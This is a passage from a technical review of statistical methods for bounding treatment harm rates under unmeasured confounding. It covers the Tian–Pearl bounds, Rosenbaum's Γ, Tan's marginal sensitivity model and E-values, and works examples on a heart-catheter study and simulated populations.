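Assuming only that ρ is not negative gives an upper limit above the true harm rate in all three populations. Assuming that ρ is at least 0.2 is correct for the first two populations but wrong for the third, where it gives an upper limit of 8.9% although the treatment harms 11.27% of people. The confidence interval would still contain 8.9% in about 94% of runs, so good coverage does not show that the assumption about ρ is correct.

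### Heart catheters in intensive care

Wu and colleagues reanalyse real data on right heart catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the artery that leads to the lungs. The procedure had been routine since the 1970s, and many doctors thought a trial would be unethical. The data cover 5,735 critically ill patients at five American medical centres between 1989 and 1994, of whom 2,184 received the catheter within 24 hours of entering intensive care. Within 30 days, 38% of the catheterised patients had died, compared with 31% of the others. After adjustment for 72 recorded characteristics, the catheter lowered survival by an estimated 5.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.3.

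| Assumption about ρ | Estimated share harmed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% to 29.0% |
| ρ is at least 0 | 7.4% to 20.7% |

The lower worst-case limit corresponds to a common ρ of 0.706 and the upper limit to −0.450. Between them, each increase of 0.1 in ρ lowers the estimate by about 1.9 points. Experts who were confident that ρ was at least 0.4 could therefore lower the upper limit to roughly 13%. The lower limit of 7.4% does not depend on ρ or on any other assumption about how the two potential outcomes are related. If the 72 characteristics capture the confounding, at least 7.4% of patients died within 30 days because of the catheter.

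### Whether anyone can know ρ

No one can check these choices with data. The argument for a non-negative ρ is that a patient's general health affects the result with or without treatment. That is plausible in intensive care, where some patients are much sicker than others. But ρ describes how the two potential outcomes go together among patients with the same records, and hospitals record many signs of severity. The more of the differences in severity the 72 characteristics capture, the less remains to make ρ positive. If they captured nearly all of them, ρ would be close to zero and the harm rate close to 20.7%.

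ρ can also be negative. For example, a drug might prevent clots but cause bleeding. Among patients who look alike in the records, those prone to clots do badly without the drug and well with it, and those prone to bleeding do the reverse. If these differences matter more than general health, the product μ0(1 − μ1) understates the harm rate. Doctors would need to know the drug's mechanism to rule out a negative ρ, and for a new drug they may not know it.

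Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, criticise the use of ρ because its range depends on the success rates, so the same value can mean quite different things in two groups. In the example above, a ρ of 0.5 leaves 1.7% harmed, but if the success rate with treatment were 0.75 instead of 0.5, ρ could not exceed 0.33. They prefer the odds ratio between the two potential outcomes, which is the odds of doing well with treatment among people who would do well without it, divided by the same odds among people who would not. It can take any value from zero to infinity whatever the success rates. In the example, an odds ratio of 5 gives a harm rate of 5.6%. Wu and colleagues chose ρ because it gives simpler formulas. Under the most common assumption, the choice doesn't matter, since a ρ of at least 0 and an odds ratio of at least 1 give the same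 upper limit.

*Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials* proposes a question that doctors may find easier to answer. Among similar patients, how much could the chance of doing well on the drug differ between those who would do well without it and those who would do badly? The paper applies this to a trial of oxytocin for 577 women whose placenta had not come away after birth. Its three authors judged that the difference was at most 20 percentage points in either direction, which they considered conservative. Under that assumption, the drug would help between 10% and 35% of the women, compared with 0% to 38% without the assumption. The share harmed would be similar, because the trial found almost no average effect. The 20-point limit is still a judgement, but doctors can dispute it.

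Varying ρ tests sensitivity to how the two outcomes are paired, but not to hidden confounding, because it takes μ0 and μ1 as correct. In the catheter study, doctors may have chosen the procedure for patients who looked worse in ways that nobody wrote down. Deaths from the illness would then appear in the adjusted figures as harm from the catheter, whatever the value of ρ. Hidden confounding can also make harm look smaller than it is. If Peña's analyst cannot see group membership but correctly assumes that ρ is not negative, the upper limit on harm is 0.111 × 0.55, or 6.1%. But if the two outcomes are independent within the majority and within the minority, the true harm rate is 6.6%.

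## Bounds that assume nothing about confounding, and limits on outcome probabilities

Choosing a value of ρ does not address hidden confounding. Researchers who work with causal graphs, the diagrams of cause and effect that Judea Pearl developed, start with that problem. They work out what can be concluded from the records no matter how people came to be treated, and they narrow the answer only with information they have, such as a trial of the same drug. Most of this work builds on limits that Tian and Pearl (2000) derived in *Probabilities of Causation*. These limits apply to the share of people whom a treatment helps, which Tian and Pearl call the probability of necessity and sufficiency. Swapping the treated and the untreated gives the limits for harm.

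### Who could have been harmed

If a person of the harmed type got the treatment, the records show a bad outcome, and if not, a good one. Treated people who did well and untreated people who did badly therefore cannot be of the harmed type. That leaves

harm rate ≤ P(treated, bad outcome) + P(untreated, good outcome).

The argument assumes only consistency, which means that a person's recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the treatment they got. It assumes nothing about why people were treated or how their two potential outcomes are related. The lower limit is zero, because all the treated people who did badly might also have done badly without treatment, and all the untreated people who did well might also have done well with treatment.

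To check that the limits are sharp, Tian and Pearl split each of the four types into treated and untreated people, which makes eight unknown shares. The records fix four sums of two shares each. For example, the share of people who were treated and did badly is the treated harmed share plus the treated never-well share. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds the smallest and largest harmed share consistent with these sums.

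In Peña's population, 13.2% of people are treated and die, and 8.4% are untreated and survive, so the treatment harms at most 21.6%. The analyst who mistook the observed survival rates for the true averages got a limit of 11.1%. Both limits come from the death rate among the treated (0.55) and the survival rate among the untreated (0.111). Under unconfoundedness, the limit is the smaller of the two rates. Without that assumption, it is their average, weighted by the shares of people treated (0.24) and untreated (0.76).

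Anyone the bound rules out as harmed could have been helped, so the upper limits on harm and benefit always add up to 100%. Here they are 21.6% and 78.4%. The average effect can then lie anywhere from −0.216 to 0.784, a range that always includes zero, so records alone can never prove that a treatment hurts or helps anyone. They can prove that harm is rare, but only in unusual cases. For example, they can show that treating everyone meets a harm budget of 5% only if at least 95% of the people in them are treated successes or untreated failures.

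Peña points out that recorded characteristics do not narrow this bound for the whole population. The bound is a plain sum, so calculating it within groups and averaging gives the same number. The group bounds are still useful for designing a policy, which can limit treatment to groups where the bound is low.

### Adding a trial to the records

Suppose a trial in the same population supplies μ1 and μ0, and let p be the share of people who do well in ordinary practice, where some get the treatment and some do not. Tian and Pearl's limits become

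lower limit = max( 0, μ0 − μ1, p − μ1, μ0 − p )

upper limit = min( μ0, 1 − μ1, P(treated, bad) + P(untreated, good), μ0 − μ1 + P(treated, good) + P(untreated, bad) ).

The term p − μ1 is the drop in the share of people who do well when everyone is treated instead of following ordinary practice. This change affects outcomes only for people who had gone untreated, so any drop must come from treatment harming some of them, and the harm rate is at least p − μ1. The term μ0 − p works the same way for people who had been treated. The last term in the upper limit uses the fact that the share harmed equals the share helped minus the average effect.

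A trial alone proves that a treatment harms some people only if the treatment does worse on average. The trial and the records together also prove it whenever p falls outside the range between μ0 and μ1. If treatment is unrelated to people's prospects, p cannot fall outside this range because it is a weighted average of μ0 and μ1, and the records add nothing to the trial. So hidden confounding, which biases estimates of the average effect, makes the records useful here. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that people's choices reflect hidden factors that also affect how they respond to the drug.

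They illustrate this with an invented drug for a deadly disease. In the trial, men and women respond almost identically. A later survey covers 2,000 men and 2,000 women who could choose whether to take the drug.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: survival with the drug | 49% | 48.9% |
| Trial: survival without it | 21% | 21% |
| Survey: share who took the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Survey: survival among takers | 70% | 27% |
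| Survey: survival among avoiders | 70% | 70% |
| Share the drug helps | 49% | 27.9% |
| Share the drug harms | 21% | 0% |

In the survey, 49% of all men took the drug and lived (70% of the 70% who took it). According to the trial, the same share would live if all men took it. So every man who could survive on the drug was already taking it, and the 21% who avoided it and lived would have died on it. In the formula, the lower limit is p − μ1 = 0.70 − 0.49 = 0.21, and the upper limit is μ0, which is also 0.21.

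The same reasoning shows that the drug harms no women. Those who avoided the drug and lived make up 21% of all women. Since 21% of women would live if nobody took the drug, none of the takers would have survived without it, so it harmed none of them. The trial also implies that all the avoiders would have lived on the drug, so it would not have harmed them either.

Mueller and Pearl chose numbers that make the limits coincide. Every man in their survey who could survive under at least one of the two choices made a choice that kept him alive. Real choices are unlikely to be so good, which leaves the limits further apart. In Peña's population, p is 0.192, between the true averages of 0.12 and 0.42, so adding the records to a trial leaves the limits at 0 and 0.12.

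Comparing survival levels across two studies is a more serious weakness. Trials recruit patients by strict health criteria, and taking part can change how patients respond. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge both problems but assume, for clarity, that neither arises. If the trial had recruited sicker men than the survey did, survival could be 49% in one and 70% in the other even if the drug harmed nobody. An ordinary trial analysis is less exposed to this, because sicker recruits lower survival in both arms, but here the mismatch directly distorts the harm rate. Researchers can check that μ1 is at least P(treated, good) and at most 1 − P(treated, bad), and do the same for μ0, but two mismatched studies can pass these checks.

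Combining trial and observational data can identify people a drug harmed without narrowing the bounds on the harm rate. In Tian and Pearl's hypothetical lawsuit over a death, 1.6% of trial patients given the drug died, as did 1.4% of those not given it. In ordinary practice, half the patients took the drug, and 0.2% of those who took it died, compared with 2.8% of those who didn't. Patients who didn't take it and died make up 1.4% of all patients, which is also the share who would die if nobody took the drug. So everyone who would die without the drug was among those who didn't take it, and every patient who took it and died would otherwise have lived. Yet the bounds on the harm rate are 0.2% and 1.6%, the same as from the trial alone.

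Researchers disagree about whether such findings should change treatment decisions. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) argues that the survey data show the harm to the men, and that an analysis without paired outcomes would also find it if it used those data.

Later work tightens or extends these bounds. Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'*, calculates bounds within groups and averages them, which can narrow the bounds once a trial is included. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows them when researchers know only part of the causal graph. For treatments with more than two versions, *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives explicit bounds, and *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves such bounds sharp. Shu, Lei and Li (2026), in *General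 Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge*, narrow the bounds using recorded characteristics and steps between treatment and outcome.

### Limits on outcome probabilities

When no trial exists, Peña asks the analyst to limit how much outcomes can vary with the hidden factor. The factor must account for all the confounding, so that among people who share its value, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. Four sensitivity parameters describe it:

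- m1 and M1 are the lowest and highest chances of a good outcome with treatment, across the levels of the hidden factor.
- m0 and M0 are the lowest and highest chances without treatment.

The success rate that the untreated would have had with the treatment is an average of the rates at the different levels of the hidden factor, so it must lie between m1 and M1. Hence

P(treated, good) + P(untreated) · m1 ≤ μ1 ≤ P(treated, good) + P(untreated) · M1,

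and μ0 has matching limits that use m0 and M0. Peña puts these into Tian and Pearl's formulas. Write s1 and s0 for the observed success rates of treated and untreated people. The limits on harm then simplify to

lower limit = P(treated) · max(m0 − s1, 0) + P(untreated) · max(s0 − M1, 0)

upper limit = P(treated) · min(1 − s1, M0) + P(untreated) · min(s0, 1 − m1).

The treatment harms a treated person only if that person did badly and would have done well without it. The harmed share of the treated therefore cannot exceed either their failure rate, 1 − s1, or the success rate they would have had without treatment, which is at most M0. This gives the upper limit's term for the treated, and the same reasoning gives its term for the untreated. Setting M0 to 1 and m1 to 0 gives the assumption-free bound.

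In the running example, only M0 matters to the upper limit. An epidemiologist might be confident that no group survives untreated more than 40% of the time, even if they cannot record who belongs to the minority.

| What the analyst knows or assumes | Upper limit on harm |
|---|---|
| Records only, any confounding | 0.216 |
| M0 is at most 0.4 | 0.18 |
| M0 is at most 0.3, the true value | 0.156 |
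| Group membership recorded | 0.12 |

Peña reports a limit of 0.18 for an epidemiologist with a rough idea of the parameters. Even the true value of M0 gives a limit above 0.12, because the formula assumes that treated people would have survived untreated at the minority's rate of 0.30, when their actual rate would have been 0.15 because most of them belong to the majority. The parameters do not restrict how strongly the hidden factor affects who gets treated, so the bound must allow for almost all treated patients being in the minority. Limits on the treatment odds restrict that effect.

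The death rate among the treated is 0.55, and an M0 at or above that value does not improve on the assumption-free bound. Guessing an M0 below 0.15 gives an upper limit below 0.12, which is too low, and the mistake would show in the records only if the guess were below 0.111. The lower limit is zero for all parameter values, because it can be positive only if treated people fared worse than untreated people in the records.

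Peña also combines harm and benefit in one score. Each person helped counts as 1, and each person harmed counts as −1.5, one unit for the death and half a unit for the lost chance to cure somebody else. Rough guesses put the share helped between 0.15 and 0.65, the share harmed between 0 and 0.18, and the average effect at 0.15 or more. The average effect is the share helped minus the share harmed, so if 18% are harmed, at least 33% must be helped. The worst score is therefore 0.33 − 0.27, or 0.06. Ignoring the limit on the average effect would give 0.15 − 0.27, or −0.12. The paper prints the worst score as −0.06, which is a sign error. With the correct figure, the treatment does more good than harm throughout the range.

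A simpler version, in Peña (2024), *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Any Contrast under Unmeasured Confounding*, uses the same lowest and highest outcome probabilities for both arms. It applies to average effects, and its bounds always include zero. In data on pregnant women, 49% of those with vitamin D deficiency had urinary incontinence, compared with 38% of the others. The effect of the deficiency lies between 0 and 11 percentage points under the tightest parameters the data allow, and between −42 and 58 points under the loosest.

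### A measured stand-in for the hidden factor

Sometimes the records contain a proxy, a variable that reflects the hidden factor but is otherwise unrelated to treatment and outcome. In Peña's example, the proxy is whether a person sought help for an unrelated illness in the past year, which 80% of the majority and 30% of the minority did. Adjusting for it removes part of the confounding and moves the apparent benefit from 0.34 to 0.33, closer to the true 0.30.

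The adjusted figure must lie between the crude figure and the true one if the hidden factor shifts survival in the same direction with and without treatment. We can't check this condition directly, but Peña relies on an earlier result that it holds if and only if the proxy shifts survival in the same direction in both arms, which we can check in the records. The result applies only when the hidden factor and the proxy each have two levels, whereas real confounding usually involves many factors.

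In the example, the proxy lowers the upper limit on the share helped from 0.79 to 0.45, but the limit on harm stays at 0.22. Minority patients are more likely to be treated and also to survive, so the adjusted rates give an upper limit on μ1 and a lower limit on μ0. Reducing the limit on harm requires a lower limit on μ1 or an upper limit on μ0. A proxy would give these if doctors had favoured patients with poor prospects, as they often do with risky treatments.

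Peña tested a version that needs no condition on direction, using 100,000 randomly generated populations. It narrowed the limits on benefit in 70% of them, by an average of 0.17 in those cases. Random populations may differ greatly from real ones, so this is weak evidence about how often a proxy would help in practice.

### Capping the share who do well either way

Experts may know more about people who do not need the treatment than about people whom it harms. A gene variant might let some patients recover on their own, for instance. Peña (2023), in *On the Probability of Immunity*, calls people who do well either way immune. The harmed are those who would do well untreated, minus the immune. If at most a share ε is immune, then

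harm rate ≥ μ0 − ε, and share helped ≥ μ1 − ε.

Peña imagines a company whose drug cures 76% of patients in a trial, while 31% recover without it. These add up to 107%, so at least 7% must be immune, meaning they recover with or without the drug. Combining the trial with observational data gives bounds of 45% and 61% on the share of patients the drug helps, so the company can't yet advertise that it helps at least half. Other researchers then report that at most 25% of people are immune, which raises the lower bound to 51%, and the company advertises the claim.

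The same report also raises the lower limit on harm from zero to 6%, though Peña does not point this out. If 31% recover without the drug and at most 25% recover either way, the drug must stop at least the remaining 6% from recovering. The upper limit on harm stays at 16%, because reducing it would require a lower limit on the share who recover either way.

### How wide the bounds are

*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, compared several methods on 2,000 simulated populations, sampling 500 people from each. A hidden factor affected both treatment and outcome. Tian and Pearl's formula and two general optimisation programs gave the same limits on the share of people helped by treatment. These limits always contained the true value but covered 52% of the possible range on average. The upper limits on harm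 and benefit add up to 100%, so the range for harm would average 48%.

An approximate method gave a slightly narrower range (48% for the share helped) but missed the true value in 0.8% of populations. Another method limits the hidden factor's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Even with the true entropy, its range averaged 69%, wider than the formula's. An extra assumption can never widen a sharp bound, so this method must discard information that the formula uses. In separate simulations, it gave a narrower range than the formula when the hidden factor hardly varied (36% compared with 48%).

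Ranges this wide will rarely settle a decision, so it matters whether analysts can defend narrower ones. Peña's parameters are easy to discuss because they are ordinary probabilities. A doctor can say whether any group of untreated patients survives more than 40% of the time, but might find it much harder to put a number on a correlation between two potential outcomes. However, the hidden factor represents every unrecorded confounder, and M0 is the survival rate of untreated patients with the most favorable combination of them. That rate could be close to 1 for patients who are young, fit, well cared for and only mildly ill, even if hardly anyone fits that description. As an analyst accounts for more confounders, the defensible values of M0 and m1 move toward 1 and 0, and the upper limit on harm moves toward the assumption-free bound.

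## Limiting how strongly hidden factors affect who is treated

Peña's parameters do not limit how strongly hidden factors affect treatment. Most statisticians who study hidden confounding do set such a limit, and they let hidden factors affect outcomes by any amount. They developed their methods for average effects, but the methods bound the same unseen outcomes that a harm rate depends on.

*Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) describes a case in which hidden confounding probably concealed harm. In 1990 a review of observational studies found strong support for the idea that dietary carotenoids reduce lung cancer risk. Four years later a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene. People who take vitamin supplements tend to be healthier and better off to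 begin with, and the earlier studies probably did not fully adjust for this.

The approach began with the debate over smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might cause both. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered in 1959 that the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the association. Few people thought that likely, which strengthened the case against smoking.

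### Rosenbaum's Γ for matched pairs

Paul Rosenbaum turned this reasoning into a general method in 1987. Researchers pair each treated person with an untreated one who has the same recorded characteristics. Without hidden confounding, both members of a pair had the same odds of treatment. Rosenbaum lets the odds differ by at most a factor Γ (gamma), so that

1/Γ ≤ (odds of treatment for one member) ÷ (odds for the other) ≤ Γ.

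If exactly one member of a matched pair got the treatment, the chance that it was a given member lies between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ). With Γ = 2, that is between one third and two thirds.

Suppose the two members had different results in 100 pairs, and the treated member did worse in 70 of them. If the treatment affects nobody, the same person in each pair would have done worse anyway, and Γ limits the chance that this person was the treated one. With Γ = 1 the chance is one half, and 70 or more such pairs would almost never occur. With Γ = 1.5 the chance is at most 0.6, and 70 or more would occur at most about 2.5% of the time. With Γ = 2 they could occur more than a quarter of the time. The pairs are therefore good evidence that the treatment has an effect if Γ is 1.5, but not if it is 2.

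This method needs matched data, and it tests whether the treatment affected anyone at all. To get a confidence interval for the size of the effect, researchers usually also assume that the effect is the same for everyone. That assumption is useless for studying harm, because a treatment with the same benefit for everyone harms nobody. *Bounds on the conditional and average treatment effect with unobserved confounding factors* later applied Γ to unmatched data and dropped the assumption of a constant effect.<br>

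### Tan's marginal sensitivity model

Zhiqiang Tan proposed a different comparison in 2006. Instead of comparing two people, the marginal sensitivity model compares a person's odds of treatment given the hidden factor with the odds for everyone who has the same recorded characteristics. Write e(x, u) for the chance of treatment among people with recorded characteristics x and hidden factor u. The model requires

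1/Λ ≤ [ e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u)) ] ÷ [ e(x) / (1 − e(x)) ] ≤ Λ.

With Λ = 1, hidden factors have no effect on treatment and unconfoundedness holds. With Λ = 2, they can at most double or halve the odds of treatment. If half of a group gets the treatment, each member's chance of getting it then lies between 33% and 67%. If 24% get it, as in Peña's population, each member's chance lies between 14% and 39%. The model puts no limit on the number of hidden factors or on their effect on outcomes. Any value of Λ from 1 upwards can fit any set of records, so no one can tell from the data that a chosen value is too low.

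Zhao and colleagues prove that Γ is at least Λ and at most Λ². If everyone's odds are within a factor of Λ of the group's odds, then any two people's odds differ by at most a factor of Λ². The group's odds always lie between the lowest and highest individual odds, so if any two people's odds differ by at most a factor of Γ, everyone's odds are within a factor of Γ of the group's.

Unlike Γ, Λ also depends on how common the hidden factor is. In Peña's population, the odds of treatment are 1.5 in the minority and 0.25 in the majority, so Γ is 6 regardless of the groups' sizes. Λ is 4.75 when the minority makes up 10% of people and would be 2.67 if it made up half. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments* (2025) points out that the marginal model can give tighter bounds for this reason, if the analyst has a credible idea of how the hidden factor is distributed.

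### What Λ implies for the unseen outcomes

For a yes-or-no outcome, Λ directly limits two unobserved rates, q0 and q1. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, q0 is the rate of good outcomes the treated would have had without treatment, and q1 is the rate the untreated would have had with it. The observed rates of good outcomes in the same group are p0 for the untreated and p1 for the treated (Peña's s0 and s1).

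The hidden factor can be the outcome Y(0) itself. Out of 1,000 people in Peña's population, 240 get the treatment, and 36 of them would survive without it. Of the 760 others, 84 survive. The odds of treatment are therefore 36 to 84 among people who would survive untreated and 240 to 760 in the whole population, so the first odds are 1.36 times the second. By Bayes' rule, this ratio always equals q0 (here 36/240, or 0.15) divided by p0 (here 84/760, or 0.111).

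The model thus requires q0/p0 to lie between 1/Λ and Λ. The same must hold for the rates of bad outcomes, (1 − q0)/(1 − p0). Solving both conditions for the largest q0 gives

q0 ≤ min( Λ · p0, 1 − (1 − p0)/Λ ).

The same steps give the smallest rate that the untreated would have had with treatment:

q1 ≥ max( p1/Λ, 1 − Λ · (1 − p1) ).

Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021) derive these formulas in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*. They also derive the opposite limits, where q0 is at least max( p0/Λ, 1 − Λ(1 − p0) ) and q1 is at most min( Λp1, 1 − (1 − p1)/Λ ). The analyst can then combine the missing and observed rates into averages, as before.

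| Λ | Highest q0 | Lowest q1 | Lowest average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.450 | 0.34 |
| 1.36 | 0.150 | 0.332 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.221 | 0.225 | 0.14 |
| 4.75 | 0.525 | 0.095 | −0.03 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | −0.22 |
| True value | 0.150 | 0.411 | 0.30 |

The last row of limits is the assumption-free bound. The treatment has a positive average effect for any Λ below 4.07, which is the ratio of the two observed survival rates, 0.45 and 0.111. At that value, each group's survival rate could have been the same with or without the treatment.

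### Why the first bounds were too wide

Earlier limits based on Λ were looser. A common way to estimate the average outcome under treatment is to weight each treated person by 1/e(x), so that they also stand in for similar people who went untreated. With hidden confounding, the right weight is unknown. Zhao and colleagues let each person's weight vary separately within the range that Λ allows and searched for the highest and lowest weighted averages. They also showed how to get a confidence interval by resampling the data. The method was quick to compute and easy to explain, and it made the marginal model popular.

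Dorn and Guo (2021) showed in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* that these intervals are too wide even with unlimited data. Suppose a population has two equally large groups, A and B, and half of each group is treated. All the treated people in A do well, and all those in B do badly. With Λ = 2, each weight can lie between 1.5 and 3. Giving everyone in A a weight of 3 and everyone in B a weight of 1.5 puts the share of people who do well under treatment at 67%, and reversing the weights puts it at 33%.

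Neither answer is possible. Half of group A got the treatment, so giving them weights of 3 would make them represent 1.5 times as many people as the group contains. The weights in each group must average 2, which makes the average outcome exactly 50%. The formulas for the missing rates give the same result, since the lowest possible q1 is 1 when p1 is 1, and the highest possible q1 is 0 when p1 is 0.

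When there are many recorded characteristics, the correct weights must satisfy infinitely many constraints, because they have to reproduce the population's make-up in every respect. Tan noticed these constraints in 2006 but thought it was impossible to compute with them all. Dorn and Guo proved that a single constraint is enough. For the upper limit, it involves the outcome level that a fraction Λ/(1 + Λ) of treated people with the same characteristics fall below (two-thirds if Λ = 2). In the worst case, people above that level get the largest weight and people below it get the smallest. For a yes-or-no outcome, the level can only be 0 or 1, which is why the limits on the missing rates have two terms.

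The gain is larger when the records predict outcomes well. In one of Dorn and Guo's examples, with Λ = 2, the sharp interval for the average outcome under treatment runs from −0.27 to 0.27. The older interval widens without limit as the recorded characteristic varies more, although that variation is not evidence of hidden confounding. If the characteristic has a standard deviation of 3, the older interval extends at least from −0.85 to 0.85.

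They also apply both methods to 668 American craftsmen and labourers in 1978. Union members earned about 26% more than similar non-members, but members may have been more skilled, and the survey did not record skill. With Λ = 2, the sharp method's confidence interval for the wage effect is still entirely above zero, while the older method's interval includes zero. The tighter intervals are less reliable in small samples. In simulations with 500 people, the 90% confidence intervals from one version of the sharp method covered the true limits only 85% of the time, while the older method's intervals covered them every time.

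Dorn and Guo's guarantees for estimates assume a continuous outcome. Dorn and colleagues extended them to yes-or-no outcomes, where the analyst needs only the usual models of treatment and outcome. The estimated limits are valid in large samples if either model is correct, and sharp if the outcome model is correct. Kallus's estimates of the worst-case harm limits behave similarly. Under the marginal model, the worst cases for the average outcomes with and without treatment can occur together, so subtracting one sharp limit from the other gives a sharp limit on the average effect. Under Rosenbaum's model, this subtraction needs an extra assumption to give a sharp limit.

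### Λ depends on what it is measured against

In Peña's population, Λ is either 1.36 or 4.75, depending on which hidden factor the analyst has in mind.

| Hidden factor | Λ | Γ |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome with treatment, Y(1) | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Outcome without treatment, Y(0) | 1.36 | 1.42 |
| Both outcomes together, if independent within each group | 1.58 | 1.75 |
| Membership of the minority | 4.75 | 6 |

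Minority members are much more likely to get the treatment, but they are only a quarter of the people who would survive without it. Those survivors therefore have a 30% chance of treatment (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6), not far above the 24% in the whole population. The outcome is an imperfect sign of group membership, so comparing treatment rates by outcome averages out much of the difference between the groups.

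Tan (2022), in *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding*, proves that the two versions of the model allow the same averages for a given Λ. If the limit holds for a factor that accounts for all the confounding, it also holds for each outcome. Conversely, if it holds for an outcome, the outcome itself is a hidden factor that satisfies it. But a real confounder, such as minority membership, need not have the same Λ as the outcome.

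An expert who knows how doctors treat minority patients would set Λ at 4.75. The bounds would be correct but very loose, with q0 as high as 0.525 when it is really 0.15, because the model allows for a hidden factor that multiplies the odds of treatment by 4.75 for exactly those people who would survive untreated. Minority membership does not come close to identifying those people. Setting Λ at 1.36 would give the exact q0, but that choice depends on how often doctors treat people who would have survived anyway, which few experts could estimate. Dorn and colleagues suggest keeping specific confounders in mind when choosing Λ, which makes the question easier to answer but leads to the larger value.

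The middle row matters for harm because harm involves both outcomes at once. Λ measured against the pair is at least as large as Λ measured against either outcome alone, and its exact value depends on how the two outcomes are paired, which nobody can observe.

### Other ways to measure hidden confounding

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, limit the hidden factor's links to treatment and to outcome together. Let a be the largest ratio between how common any level of the factor is among the treated and among the untreated. Let b be the largest ratio between the chances of the outcome at two levels of the factor, within either arm. If the treatment appears to raise the chance of the outcome, then

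true risk ratio ≥ observed risk ratio ÷ [ ab / (a + b − 1) ].

In Peña's population, a is 4.75, the same as Λ, and b is 3, because minority patients survive untreated three times as often. The bounding factor in brackets is 2.11. The observed ratio of survival rates is 4.07, so the true ratio, which is 3.5, must be at least 1.93. With Λ = 4.75 alone, the analyst could not rule out that the treatment has no average effect. Knowing also that the hidden factor at most triples survival lets the analyst rule this out.

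They also derive the smallest hidden factor that could explain away an observed ratio RR entirely. At least one of a and b must reach

RR + √( RR · (RR − 1) ),

a number now known as the E-value. It is easy to calculate from a published result, which helps to explain its appeal. But it is 7.6 in this example if the analyst counts survivors and 2.6 if the analyst counts deaths, although the data are the same. The formula also limits a ratio of averages, while the harm limits need each average separately. Ding and VanderWeele qualify their title as well. They need no assumptions to say how strong a confounder would have to be, but an analyst who picks values for a and b is making one.

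**Differences and ratios between outcomes.** Another option is to limit the gap between the missing rate and the observed one. Levis, Kennedy and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic interventions, sensitivity analysis, and optimal transport*, use a limit that, for the outcomes here, reads

|q0 − p0| ≤ d and |q1 − p1| ≤ d.

In Peña's population both gaps are 3.9 percentage points. Setting d = 0.04 would bound q0 above by 0.151 and q1 below by 0.41, both very close to the true values. Doctors can discuss d in percentage points of survival without learning a new scale. But d measures the result of the confounding rather than the process behind it, so it can't be set directly from knowledge of how doctors choose patients.

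*Vector incremental treatment effects* (2026) instead limits the ratio between the unseen and the observed average. For the untreated outcome, this keeps q0/p0 between 1/r and r for a chosen r. The method works for any outcome with a known minimum and maximum, once the analyst rescales it. But adding the same amount to every outcome changes the ratio, so analysts can compare values of r only if they measure outcomes from the same zero point.

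**Variance explained.** Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) work with linear regression. Let RA be the share of the variation in treatment that the hidden factor explains beyond the records, and RY the share of the variation in outcomes that it explains beyond the records and the treatment. The bias in the estimated effect then has size

√( RY · RA / (1 − RA) ) · (sY / sA),

where sY is the standard deviation left in the outcome after accounting for the records and the treatment, and sA is the one left in the treatment after accounting for the records. Minority membership explains 7.9% of the variation in treatment and 2.5% of the remaining variation in survival. The formula gives a bias of 0.039, which is exactly the difference between the apparent benefit of 0.339 and the true 0.30. Analysts can calculate the same percentages for recorded factors and compare them. For yes-or-no outcomes the percentages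 can mislead, though. A factor that triples untreated survival sounds important, and one that explains 2.5% of the variation does not, but here they are the same factor.

**More flexible versions of Λ.** A single limit has to cover the most confounded group. If a hidden trait doubles the odds of treatment for women and quadruples them for men, a limit for everyone must allow for the men. *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions* (2020) shows that Rosenbaum's bounds are then loose for one group or the other except in special cases. Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis*, let the limit vary. They require

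s⁻(a, x) ≤ P(u | x, a) / P(u | x) ≤ s⁺(a, x),

which compares how common a level u of the hidden factor is among people who got treatment a with how common it is among everyone with the same records. Particular choices of s⁻ and s⁺ give Tan's model. Others relax or tighten the limit for particular groups, for example when a genetic risk is known not to matter at certain ages. The approach also covers doses, several treatments at once and treatments that change over time. In exchange, the analyst has to defend a whole function instead of one number.

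Extra data can also tighten the bounds for a given Λ. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (2026) adds an instrument, a variable that changes who gets the treatment but affects the outcome only through the treatment. For a medical treatment, distance to the nearest clinic might qualify. Limits on the treatment odds can then narrow the range allowed by the instrument alone.

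**The share of confounded people.** Bonvini and Kennedy (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis via the Proportion of Unmeasured Confounding*, ask how many people are confounded instead of how strongly. They assume that treatment is as good as random for all but a share ε of people, given the records, and allow any confounding in the rest. If there are no recorded characteristics, their limits on the average effect simplify to

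observed difference − ε · (1 − g) and observed difference + ε · g,

where g = P(treated) · p0 + P(untreated) · (1 − p1). The limits move in a straight line from the observed difference, at ε = 0, to the assumption-free bound, at ε = 1. Sometimes the records suggest a value for ε. In one study of American dialysis patients, the key confounder was a blood measurement that was missing for 10.6% of them. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) shows that, without recorded characteristics, limiting this share also implies a limit of Tan's kind.

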